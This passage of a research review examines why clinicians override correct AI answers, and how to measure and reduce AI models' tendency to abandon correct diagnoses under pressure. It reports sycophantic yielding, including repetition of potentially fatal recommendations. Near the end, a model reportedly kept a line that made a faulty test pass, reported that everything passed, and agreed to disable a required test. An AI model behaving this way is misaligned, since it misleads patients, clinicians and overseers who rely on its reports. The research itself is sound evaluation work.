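Dietvorst's second experiment suggests that greater self-confidence can lead people to reject an algorithm even when their confidence in the algorithm is no lower. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to meet a stricter standard. Those with the easier target were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale) and chose the model less often, though their confidence in the model was about the same as everyone else's.

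Clinicians who reject a correct answer from an AI aren't necessarily averse to algorithms, because they might have rejected the same answer from a colleague. If so, a hospital that blames aversion may waste money on reassuring staff about AI. A version of Logg's label test can easily separate the two explanations. The evaluator takes cases on which the AI and an experienced colleague independently gave the same correct answer, so that it can truthfully be attributed to either. A random half of the clinicians are told that the answer came from the AI, and the rest that it came from the colleague. If clinicians reject the answer equally often under either label, aversion to algorithms isn't the cause. Some clinicians probably will respond to the label, since two studies in Jackson's review found that those with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when told that it came from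 a human.

### Misjudging what the AI's answer adds

A person can respect an AI's answer and still combine it badly with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had each of 227 professional radiologists read past patients' chest X-rays under four conditions: alone, with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Since most chest conditions have no definitive test, the team scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

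Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates towards the AI's but didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The probabilities improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident or the radiologist was unsure, and made them worse when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. Underweighting alone can't account for the harm, since a person who gives good advice too little weight should still do at least as well as one who never receives it.

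Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together fitted the data best. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how they work. Let L be the strength of a piece of evidence, meaning how many times more likely it is if the patient has the disease than if not. Then:

correct odds = prior odds × L(own evidence) × L(AI's answer, given own evidence)

In simplified form, the radiologists behaved as if the rule were:

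reported odds = prior odds × L(own evidence) × L(AI's answer)^w, with w below 1

A w below 1 means the person gives the AI too little weight. A person who leaves out "given own evidence" treats the AI's answer as entirely new information, even though the person and the AI have looked at the same X-ray.

A hypothetical case shows how the two errors produce a wrong override. At first, the patient is as likely to have the disease as not. The radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds of disease to 3 to 1. The AI uses the same shadow, plus fine detail she can't see, and puts the odds at 1 to 3, a 25% chance. She should adopt the AI's estimate because it already includes everything she knows. If she treats it as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying 3 by ⅓ to get even odds. If she also gives the estimate half weight (w = 0.5), she gets odds of about 1.7 to 1, a 63% chance,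 and diagnoses the disease even though the AI's 25% was right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to derive general conditions under which AI assistance does harm. In the model, the benefit of assistance equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. People who ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's still gain from assistance when the overlap is small, but when it is large, the penalty always outweighs the gain. The model includes no experimental data, but it suggests looking first at tasks where the person and the AI work from the same image or notes.

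To find this cause, the evaluator needs people's probabilities from before and after they see the AI's answer. One regression estimates the best weights by predicting the truth from the person's first estimate and the AI's, both as log odds. A second regression estimates the weights the person used by predicting their final estimate from the same two numbers. In the invented case, the best weights would be 0 for the radiologist's estimate and 1 for the AI's, but she used 1 for her own and 0.5 for the AI's. People might also give the AI too little weight because they are attached to their own opinions. A more specific sign of ignored overlap is that people are less accurate with the AI than without it when the AI is uncertain.

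### Good reasons to reject

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment became more accurate when they saw the patient's history, which the AI had not used. A person who has information the AI did not use should sometimes overrule it, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

An evaluator can test whether people have useful knowledge that an AI doesn't use, even without knowing what that knowledge is. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares radiologists with algorithms on groups of patients whom the algorithms can't tell apart. The radiologists did not beat the algorithms on average, but at least two radiologists did better on a sizable minority of patients. With service data, the evaluator can take cases where the AI gives the same answer with the same confidence and check whether it is wrong more often in those that people override. If it is, people know or see something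 that the system doesn't use.

People also have good reason to reject an AI's advice when it has often been wrong on similar cases. If a system often misreads images from an older scanner, a radiologist should trust it less on those images but just as much on others. Overrides should then cluster where the AI's error rate is high. If the radiologist had lost trust in the system generally, overrides would spread across all kinds of cases, including those the AI nearly always gets right.

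Sometimes a person accepts the AI's estimate but makes a different decision because one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In Agarwal's model, a radiologist reports disease when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If a missed case is nine times as harmful, the threshold is odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. A radiologist who believes an AI's estimate of 20% should then report disease, even though the AI's most likely answer is "no disease". An audit that compares only yes-or-no answers would wrongly record this as an override. Asking the radiologist for a probability as well as a decision prevents this mistake.

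Personal liability can work the same way, by making one kind of mistake worse for the clinician than for the patient. Clinicians then have reasons to override advice that their patients would not always share. In-Mind suggests that legal and ethical responsibility partly explains overrides, but this is the writers' opinion, not a tested result. An evaluator could test it by having the same clinicians judge matched cases, signing off some themselves and leaving a colleague to sign off the rest.

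### Telling justified overrides from unjustified ones

A reasonable override can still turn out wrong, so outcomes are better for judging groups of overrides than single ones. Overriding improves accuracy only if the person is right in more of the overridden cases than the AI is. On a yes-or-no question, where exactly one of them is right when they disagree, this means the person must be right more than half the time. In the Seoul middle-ear study, the AI was right in about 65 of the rejections and the person in about 33, so rejecting the AI's answers lowered accuracy.

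It helps to have people record their reason when they override the AI, such as new information, a known weakness of the system, or simple disagreement. If a hospital found that overrides based on new information were usually right and those based on simple disagreement were usually wrong, it could discourage only the overrides based on simple disagreement.

The main obstacle outside experiments is that the decision itself often determines whether anyone learns the truth. If a physician dismisses a warning and sends the patient home without a scan, the records may never show who was right. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and Agarwal and colleagues identify it as a critical difficulty for studies that rely on ordinary records. Independent experts can partly remedy it by reviewing a random sample of both accepted and overridden cases without knowing who gave which answer.

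The largest field record described here lacks such a review, so it doesn't show why radiologists accepted or rejected an AI's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, as a hospital system introduced an AI. When the AI found no clot, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time. When it flagged one, they agreed 84% of the time. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year but 12% by the second, whereas growing distrust would have raised the rate. The drop could mean that they had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking.

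The rejection rates alone aren't enough to tell whether radiologists were wrong to reject the flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled figures for algorithms of this type, which detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. Suppose a system performed at that level and 200 of every 1,000 scans showed a clot. It would correctly flag 176 scans and mistakenly flag another 112, so 39% of its flags would be false. Radiologists who rejected 30% of flags might then be right every time they rejected one, while those who rejected 12% would be accepting many false alarms. If the system were more accurate, most of the rejections by the 30% group could be mistakes.

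Repeat scans help only a little in working out whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Just 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days, and those patients were probably not typical. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, radiologist and AI agreed in 54% of the repeat scans that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot before the repeat scan.

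Mouse movements recorded in the study give more evidence about why radiologists rejected the AI's flags. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts agreed with the flags 81% of the time, as did those who hovered over about 45%. Those in between agreed 91% of the time. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who hovered least were bypassing the alerts and those who hovered most were vetting them closely. If so, the two groups rejected flags equally often for different reasons.

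Several causes can operate at once, and they may differ from person to person, so it is best to check the patterns in this table separately for each person with enough cases.

| Pattern in the data | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| After a visible AI error, people accept less advice of every kind, right or wrong | Loss of trust after an error |
| People accept the same advice more often when told that it came from a human | Aversion to algorithms |
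| People reject the same advice equally often whichever source they are told | Overweighting their own opinion |
| Seeing the AI's answer lowers accuracy when the AI is uncertain | Ignored overlap between the AI's evidence and their own |
| Among cases that the AI rates alike, it is wrong more often in those people override | Useful private information |
| Overrides cluster on types of case that the AI often gets wrong | Justified caution based on its record |
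| People's probabilities match the AI's but their decisions differ | Unequal costs of mistakes, or liability |

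## Measuring how often the AI gives up a correct answer

To measure wrong yielding, an evaluator scripts the person's side of the conversation and lets the AI reply freely. When measuring wrong override, the evaluator fixes the AI's side instead, by showing people a recorded answer.

### Running the test

1. The AI answers each question in a new conversation that contains nobody else's opinion, and the evaluator scores the answer.
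2. A scripted message challenges that answer in the same conversation.
3. The AI replies at whatever length it needs.
4. The evaluator asks for a final answer in a fixed format and scores it.
5. In a control run, the evaluator leaves out the challenge and simply asks for the final answer again.

The scores give two rates:

k (yield rate) = right first answers that the AI drops after a challenge ÷ all right first answers challenged

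c (correction rate) = wrong first answers that the AI replaces with the right one ÷ all wrong first answers challenged

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, calls these the cave rate and the correction rate. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) splits answer changes into "adversarial" and "corrective" parts, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the terms "regressive" and "progressive" sycophancy. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they share a denominator. If an AI is initially right on half the questions and gives up 20% of those answers, k is 20%, but the AI gives up a correct answer in only 10% of all challenges.

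Many evaluations report a single "flip rate", which counts changes from wrong to right answers together with changes from right to wrong. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged six models on arithmetic problems and found two different behaviours that a flip rate would record as sycophancy. Under most of the challenges, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in at least 70% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it, and the great majority of those calculations ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, mostly switched without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer, it dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones.

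The control run matters because models sometimes change their answers even when no one challenges them. On the longer arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 did so in up to 26% of cases. Without the control, an evaluator would wrongly attribute all of those changes to the challenge.

Accurate models make c hard to measure because they give few wrong answers to correct. A model that gets 97% of 200 questions right gives only six. The evaluator can add harder questions to estimate c, as long as they still measure the AI's accuracy on an ordinary sample. They can also write wrong answers into the transcript as though the AI had given them, but this can make a model seem more open to correction than it is. When Huang and Zhang inserted an answer that a model gave only occasionally, most models returned to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said next.

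### Choosing the challenges

The script should include at least three kinds of challenge: bare doubt ("Are you sure?"), a named wrong answer, and a wrong answer with reasons. It should also include true corrections when the AI starts out wrong, or the test will reward a model for never changing its answer. The prompts in *Don't Blame The Preferences* produce matched pairs of false challenges and true corrections. A language model writes convincing support for a wrong answer when the tested model was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong. Because the support is invented in both cases, a model can't do well just by accepting whichever challenge sounds better researched.

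Results for one kind of challenge don't reliably predict results for another. Huang and Zhang also tested models on 240 short moral stories. They assumed no correct answers and measured only how often the models changed their verdicts. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in 38% more of the cases than the control did, while a mild objection that named no alternative moved it in only 5% more. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13% and 22%. Across ten models, the rankings under stated opinions and under objections that named no alternative were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01).

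Giving reasons for a wrong answer can also make a model either more or less likely to give up a right one. In the medical simulations by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 without extra reasoning gave up a right diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician explained the wrong one, and 16.5% of the time when the clinician merely stated it. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did so 42.9% of the time with an explanation and 73.9% without one. Sonnet may have examined the reasons when it had some and otherwise treated the statement as an expert's judgement, but the experiment didn't test this.

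Even small changes in wording can make results misleading. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil used one sentence for each of four kinds of challenge. The small model Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer after 52.4% of emotional appeals and 37.8% of plain expressions of doubt. When they used five versions of each sentence in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the difference for that model disappeared.

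Researchers disagree about whether bare doubt ever helps. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that it breaks correct answers without repairing wrong ones, and that for short factual answers nearly all of the persuasive effect comes from naming an alternative. Lee, however, found many repairs after bare doubt. The type of question probably explains part of the conflict. Thinking again is little help to a model that can't recall who won a prize, but it can help a model find a slip in a calculation. The size of the model also matters. Among the Qwen2.5 models in the later study by Aamir and Bin Adil, which used trivia questions and several kinds of challenge, c rose from 3.6% for the smallest model to 22.9% for the largest.

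The number of options also affects c. On a yes-or-no question, any switch away from a wrong answer is a correction. With four options, a model that switches at random will pick the right answer a third of the time, and on an open question it almost never will. Evaluators should therefore compare k and c only between tests with the same format. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models it tested changed their answers more easily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases, so a yield rate from exam questions may not apply to ambiguous cases.

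Finally, people often object more than once. If an AI has an independent 10% chance of yielding to each objection, five objections will make it give up its answer 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Listening to Me!* by suggesting the wrong options on medical questions one at a time. On the board-exam questions, 14 of 17 models ended up less accurate than when they saw all the options at once. On difficult published cases, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell by only 2.3 points when it had a diagnosis to defend. But when the right response was that none of the suggestions fitted, the share of cases in which it kept to that response fell by 29.5 points. A test should include some cases where no suggestion fits, because a careful AI will sometimes have no diagnosis to offer.

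### When a challenge improves accuracy

Suppose that a user challenges every answer. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The challenge repairs (1 − a)c of all answers and destroys ak, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point. A challenge helps only if a is below c/(c + k).

Lee tested the rule on small open models, including Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The challenge said only that the user didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B had a = 85.9%, k = 3.6% and c = 49.6%:

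(0.141 × 0.496) − (0.859 × 0.036) = 0.070 − 0.031 = +0.039

Out of 1,000 questions, the model lost about 31 right answers and gained about 70, so its accuracy rose by 3.9 points. The break-even accuracy was 0.496 ÷ (0.496 + 0.036), or 93.2%. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, started at 76.6% on questions from the same set, just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%. It lost 1.2 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

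Under this rule, the more accurate an AI is, the smaller k must be for challenges to help. An AI that is right 95% of the time has few errors to correct, so challenging all its answers would do more harm than good once k passed about 5%, even if it accepted every correction.

However, people don't challenge answers at random, so a should be the AI's accuracy on the answers they challenge, which is usually lower than its overall accuracy. In the ten pooled datasets on human decisions, the AI was right in 77% of all cases, but in only 62% of those where exactly one party was right. The rates also have to come from the challenges people actually make, because someone who names the right diagnosis will get an AI to correct more of its errors than someone who just expresses doubt.

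### How reply length reversed the result

Lee also varied how much the model could write before its final answer, using a short limit of 96 tokens (perhaps 70 words) and a long limit of 1,024 tokens. MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects.

| Qwen3-4B | Yield rate (k) | Correction rate (c) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
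| ARC-Challenge, 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| MMLU, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The challenge appeared useless or slightly harmful when replies were short, because the limit cut the model off before it could find its mistakes, and it clearly helped when replies were long. The MMLU rows are a good reason to report both rates. Longer replies made the model look worse if judged by k alone, but they turned a small loss into the largest gain in the experiment.

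A limit on reply length can also hide how often the AI gives up correct answers. When Lee made OLMo-2 7B answer immediately, it never changed its answer, but with full replies it gave up 19.7% of its right answers on MMLU. Setting a generous limit and counting the replies that still reach it guards against both problems.

These results come from models with at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and from a single challenge that contained no information. They are more useful for designing tests than for predicting how today's large systems behave.

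### Conformist and stubborn models in medicine

Lopez and colleagues measured both kinds of change using 61 realistic medical case records, each cut off before the doctors began discussing the diagnosis. They tested eight models in 21 variants, which differed mostly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. They ran each variant on every case 20 times without notes, 20 times with an expert's notes, and 20 times with misleading notes.

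The expert's notes listed possible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps. The misleading notes left out the right diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. In both conditions, the model's instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

Misleading notes reduced the share of lists containing the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. Expert notes raised the share by an average of 20.4 points, but they contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying them. The misleading notes omitted the right diagnosis but never argued against it, so the 5.4-point drop is the effect of a fairly mild form of bad input. The effect of misleading notes ranged from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024,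 to a gain of 0.2 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

A further experiment tested how the model responds to open disagreement. The researchers took conversations in which the model's list included the right diagnosis and asked the model to choose the most likely one. A scripted clinician then argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen correctly, and for the right one if it hadn't. The last column of the table shows the break-even rule applied to the published rates.

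| Model variant | Correction rate (c) | Yield rate (k) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-80B, standard | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

GPT-4o accepted nearly every diagnosis the clinician proposed, and gave up its right answer in 78.5% of cases even when no expert would have considered the proposed diagnosis. The reasoning version of Qwen3 rejected nearly all proposals, including about seven in eight of those that would have corrected its mistakes.

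More reasoning moved GPT-5 from one type towards the other. Its resistance to wrong arguments (1 − k) rose from 54.3% to 93.8%, but its correction rate fell from 86.4% to 26.3%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the model is initially right. If 60% of its challenged answers were right, arguments like these would raise accuracy by about seven points for either version. If 80% were right, they would lower accuracy by 19 points for the version without reasoning and leave the other version's accuracy almost unchanged.

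Reasoning made GPT-5 harder to persuade without making it better at telling good arguments from bad. The signal detection measures used earlier for people, with c in place of h and k in place of f, give a discrimination of about 1.2 without reasoning and 0.9 with it. Bias went from −0.5, a tendency to accept arguments, to 1.1, a strong tendency to reject them. Part of the fall in c may be due to case difficulty, since the cases that a model still gets wrong after more reasoning could be harder.

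The models saw an expert's list before choosing, which affects these rates because their first choices weren't fully independent. Every case in the experiment also had the right diagnosis on the model's own list, so c probably overstates how readily a model would accept a diagnosis it had never considered.

### Yielding without a visible challenge

An AI can also adopt a person's error before any disagreement appears. In the invented emergency case, the physician asked for an assessment without mentioning her own diagnosis. If her notes had said "probable heart attack", the system might have listed heart attack first. The transcript would have contained no objection and no change of answer, and the assessment would have looked to her like an independent second opinion that agreed with hers.

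Lopez and colleagues call this "content steering." They count how many of the clinician's items appear in the AI's output when the AI has seen the clinician's notes, then subtract the number that appear when it hasn't, because two competent readers of a case will often list the same diseases anyway. Although the AI was told not to mimic the clinician, the share of the typical model's lists that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% without the notes to 93.5% with them. For recommended next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

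Some of the misleading recommendations that models repeated were dangerous. Clinicians had rated how much harm each one could do. Of those that could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. One repetition in 20 runs is a low bar for counting a failure, but a physician normally sees only one run and can't tell whether it is the bad one.

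A challenge test can't detect content the AI has already absorbed from the person, because the AI has no independent first answer to give up. The evaluator needs to run the AI on the same case with the person's opinions removed and the facts left in. For example, the evaluator would keep "pain spreads to the back" in the notes and remove "probably cardiac". Some phrases will be hard to classify as fact or opinion.

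### Mistakes in grading

A program that searches the reply for the right answer will miss many cases where the model gives in. If a model first says Mars and then agrees with the user that the planet is Venus, not Mars, its reply still contains "Mars". Aamir and Bin Adil compared this text matching with a language model that judged which answer each reply ended with. Text matching understated the rate of giving in by about 18 percentage points for one small model and 24 for the other.

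Their grading program also failed at first. It searched for the verdict "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT", so it passed every wrong answer. They noticed because a very small model appeared to answer every question correctly. Checking for results that can't be true is an easy safeguard.

Another mistake is to count a withdrawal as a switch. A challenged model may switch to a wrong answer, or it may withdraw its right answer without offering another. Llama-3.2-1B switched in 43.1% of cases and withdrew in another 8.2%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B switched in 41.8% and withdrew in only 1.4%. Combining the two exaggerates the difference in how often the models adopted a wrong answer. In the later study by Aamir and Bin Adil, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched more often after plain doubt than after emotional appeals. Counting withdrawals as switches reversed that order, although the reversed difference could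 have been due to chance.

The pair loses a right answer in both outcomes, so the evaluator should count both in k when calculating accuracy. The evaluator should still report them separately, because after a withdrawal the person can at least tell that the question is open.

In many apparent withdrawals, the model never returns to the question. For example, when a user says that all the model's friends disagree, the model may reply only that it has no friends. Depending on the model, between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals in the later study were of this type. Asking for the final answer again, as in step 4, would show whether the model still gives the correct answer.

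Language models used as graders need checking against people. When one of the authors regraded 200 replies, the grader agreed on 81%, and it marked right answers wrong more often than wrong answers right, which tends to inflate k. The grader and human reviewers agreed more closely in Peng, Wang and colleagues' *SycoEval-EM* (2026), where two physicians checked 95 conversations. In that study, simulated patients pressed 19 models for scans, antibiotics or opioids they didn't need, and the models' compliance rates, which are not measures of k, ranged from 0% to 100%.

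Technical settings also affect the labels. In the later study by Aamir and Bin Adil, running the same model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed about one label in ten. A difference of a few points between two models means little unless the evaluator ran both with the same settings.

### Results for models of late 2026

Most of the models described so far are now old. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen newer ones in October 2026 on 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frames that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model solved the problems alone. In a separate run, it saw a student's correct solution and a message from the student insisting that the work was wrong. The message said that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with the solution, and asked the model to find the mistake.

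On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected between 1.6% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) and 50.0% (the open model GLM-5.3-Flash) of correct solutions. The average was 12.4% for commercial models and 34.6% for open ones. A model's skill at solving the problems did not reliably predict how often it would confirm a correct solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% and confirmed 92.5%.

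The best of these models clearly resist a kind of pressure that would have made GPT-4o give in, but the rates only approximate k. The test used one message and had no control in which a student asked neutrally about correct work, so pressure may not have caused some of the rejections. The test also didn't measure c. The models found at least 90% of the errors researchers had planted in other solutions, so the resistant ones weren't simply approving everything.

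The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, covers even newer models and a wider range of pressure. It contains 240 team tasks, and a task counts towards a model's score only if the model can solve it alone. One teammate follows a branching script of fixed lines, any others are AI models, and no people take part.

The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost always refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct, passing at least 93% of those tests. They did much worse in negotiations, where the model and a teammate had to divide supplies such as food and firewood in the way worth most to both sides combined. Working alone with all the facts, the leading models found the best split every time. When a teammate pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to walk away, they accepted a worse split in 81%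 of runs, compared with 6% when the teammate was cooperative.

This resembles wrong yielding, because the models could find the right answer but gave it up without learning anything that changed it. But accepting a slightly worse deal to avoid getting no deal can be sensible, and the final splits still kept 95% of the best possible joint value. Telling a mistaken physician that she is right has no such justification, so the 81% is not an estimate of k for factual questions.

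More reasoning didn't make the models less likely to give in here. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy negotiator in 90% of runs at its default setting and 96% at high effort, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-5's diagnoses.

In 62% of the leading models' failures across all the tasks, the model had already identified the problem. In one coding task, Opus 5.5 took over a program to which an earlier model had added a line so that it would pass a faulty test. Opus 5.5 identified the test's error but kept the line and reported that everything passed. An evaluator who checks only whether a model can spot errors will overestimate how often it acts on them.

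Support from other teammates made some models more likely to give in. When one teammate asked Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test, it agreed in 22% of runs. When four or more teammates backed the request, it agreed in 43–48%. With fifteen neutral teammates present, it agreed in only 8%, so the size of the group wasn't the cause. Three of the other leading models never agreed. For models that give in more often when more people back a request, a test with a single scripted objector may understate how often they would give in on a hospital ward where the whole team shares the physician's mistaken view.

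## Making the AI hold correct answers without making it stubborn

A model can solve a problem alone and still drop the solution when a user objects, so making it better at solving problems won't necessarily stop it from yielding. Researchers have evidence for at least three causes: training that rewards agreement, uncertainty about the answer, and a tendency to treat unsupported statements as authoritative.

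### Why models give in

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the assistant to write replies that score well. The usual name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out its effect on a model's agreement with mistaken users. Their result can be written as:

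odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies ÷ average of e^(βr) over correcting replies)

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, β is 1, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model then agrees 40% of the time. The same training has a smaller effect on a model that rarely agreed to begin with, and one that started at 1% would still agree less than 3% of the time.

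The team tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. A language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question, and public reward models scored them. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the team picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model give in to mistaken users, but on most questions these reward models favoured correction.

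A model that is unsure of its answer has good reason to reconsider when someone disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether models reconsider by the right amount. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then reported the choice of another system and how often that system was right. Suppose that a model is 80% sure of its answer and a system that is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes's rule, the model's confidence should fall to:

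(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 63%

The model should keep its answer. In practice, the models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, which Bayes's rule doesn't justify. They also kept their answers too often when they could see them. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it.

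Uncertainty doesn't fully explain why models abandon correct answers, though. Lee found that Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, even when it had room for a full reply.

The third cause is the weight that models give to unsupported claims. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad took questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and much more often when it came from an apparently credible source. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. The models therefore seem to treat the user's claim as evidence when they answer, whether or not there is anyone to please, though training for approval might be part of the reason they give it so much weight.

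Models can be more likely to accept a wrong answer when the user claims expertise. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) gave models medical exam questions and suggested wrong answers. A plain suggestion lowered DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy by 4.2 points, while one that began with "I am a Medical Expert" lowered it by 19.8 points. Models resisted much better when the user's expertise was stated in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes.

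Some Claude models abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the clinician gave no reasons for a wrong one. Lopez and colleagues found a large gap in Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller one in Opus 4.5, which abandoned 33.9% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician argued for a wrong one and 44.2% when the clinician merely stated it. The standard version of Qwen3-80B abandoned more when the clinician gave reasons, so this pattern doesn't hold for all language models.

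### What a hospital or other deployer can do

The prompt is the quickest thing to change. Lopez and colleagues tried three changes on GPT-5 without extra reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, added a statement to her notes that she wasn't confident in her reasoning, or did both. Misleading notes had lowered the share of GPT-5's lists containing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and had lowered the other two models' shares by about three percentage points each. All three changes reversed the losses for GPT-5 and Gemini. Sonnet recovered too, and with the statement of uncertainty it did slightly better than with no notes (73.0% against 70.5%). The models kept the large benefit they got from an expert's notes. However, the changes made GPT-5 and Gemini hardly any more likely to rank the right diagnosis first.

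These results suggest that k falls without c getting much worse, but the experiment didn't measure either rate directly because nobody openly disagreed with the model. A model told that the clinician is inexperienced might also reject her arguments for a correct diagnosis.

General instructions to stand firm have worked less well. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, which had no measurable effect on k (7.9% to 7.3%) or c (13.4% to 14.2%), though replies were short. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that prompts against sycophancy made models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow reliable sources. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models). A deployer who tests only whether the prompt reduces k could miss a serious drop in c.

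Lopez and colleagues also studied harmful recommendations that models copied from the misleading notes. Besides changing the prompt, they tried running the model 20 times on each case and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs.

| Worst likely harm | Repeated in any of 20 runs, before and after new prompts (three models) | Repeated in any run, then in most runs (21 model variants) |
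|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% → 20.7% | 58.4% → 21.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% → 19.0% | 54.6% → 23.0% |
| Severe | 31.1% → 23.5% | 41.0% → 9.7% |
| Death | 29.6% → 23.5% | 32.1% → 5.3% |

The new prompts worked worst on the most dangerous recommendations. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal ones with its original prompt and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the new prompts. These percentages imply that there were only 27 such recommendations, of which GPT-5 repeated 11 with the original prompt and 10 to 14 with the new prompts. That sample is too small to show that any new prompt made things worse, but the results show no sign of a reliable improvement either.

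The filter looks far better partly because of how the comparison works. A recommendation that appears in one run in five has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, but almost no chance of appearing in more than half of them. The comparison would count it as completely removed by the filter, even though a physician who saw a single run would have had only a one-in-five chance of seeing it. The fall from 32.1% to 5.3% therefore overstates the benefit to that physician, although 5.3% is still low. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal recommendations in most runs, so the filter offers little protection with those models.

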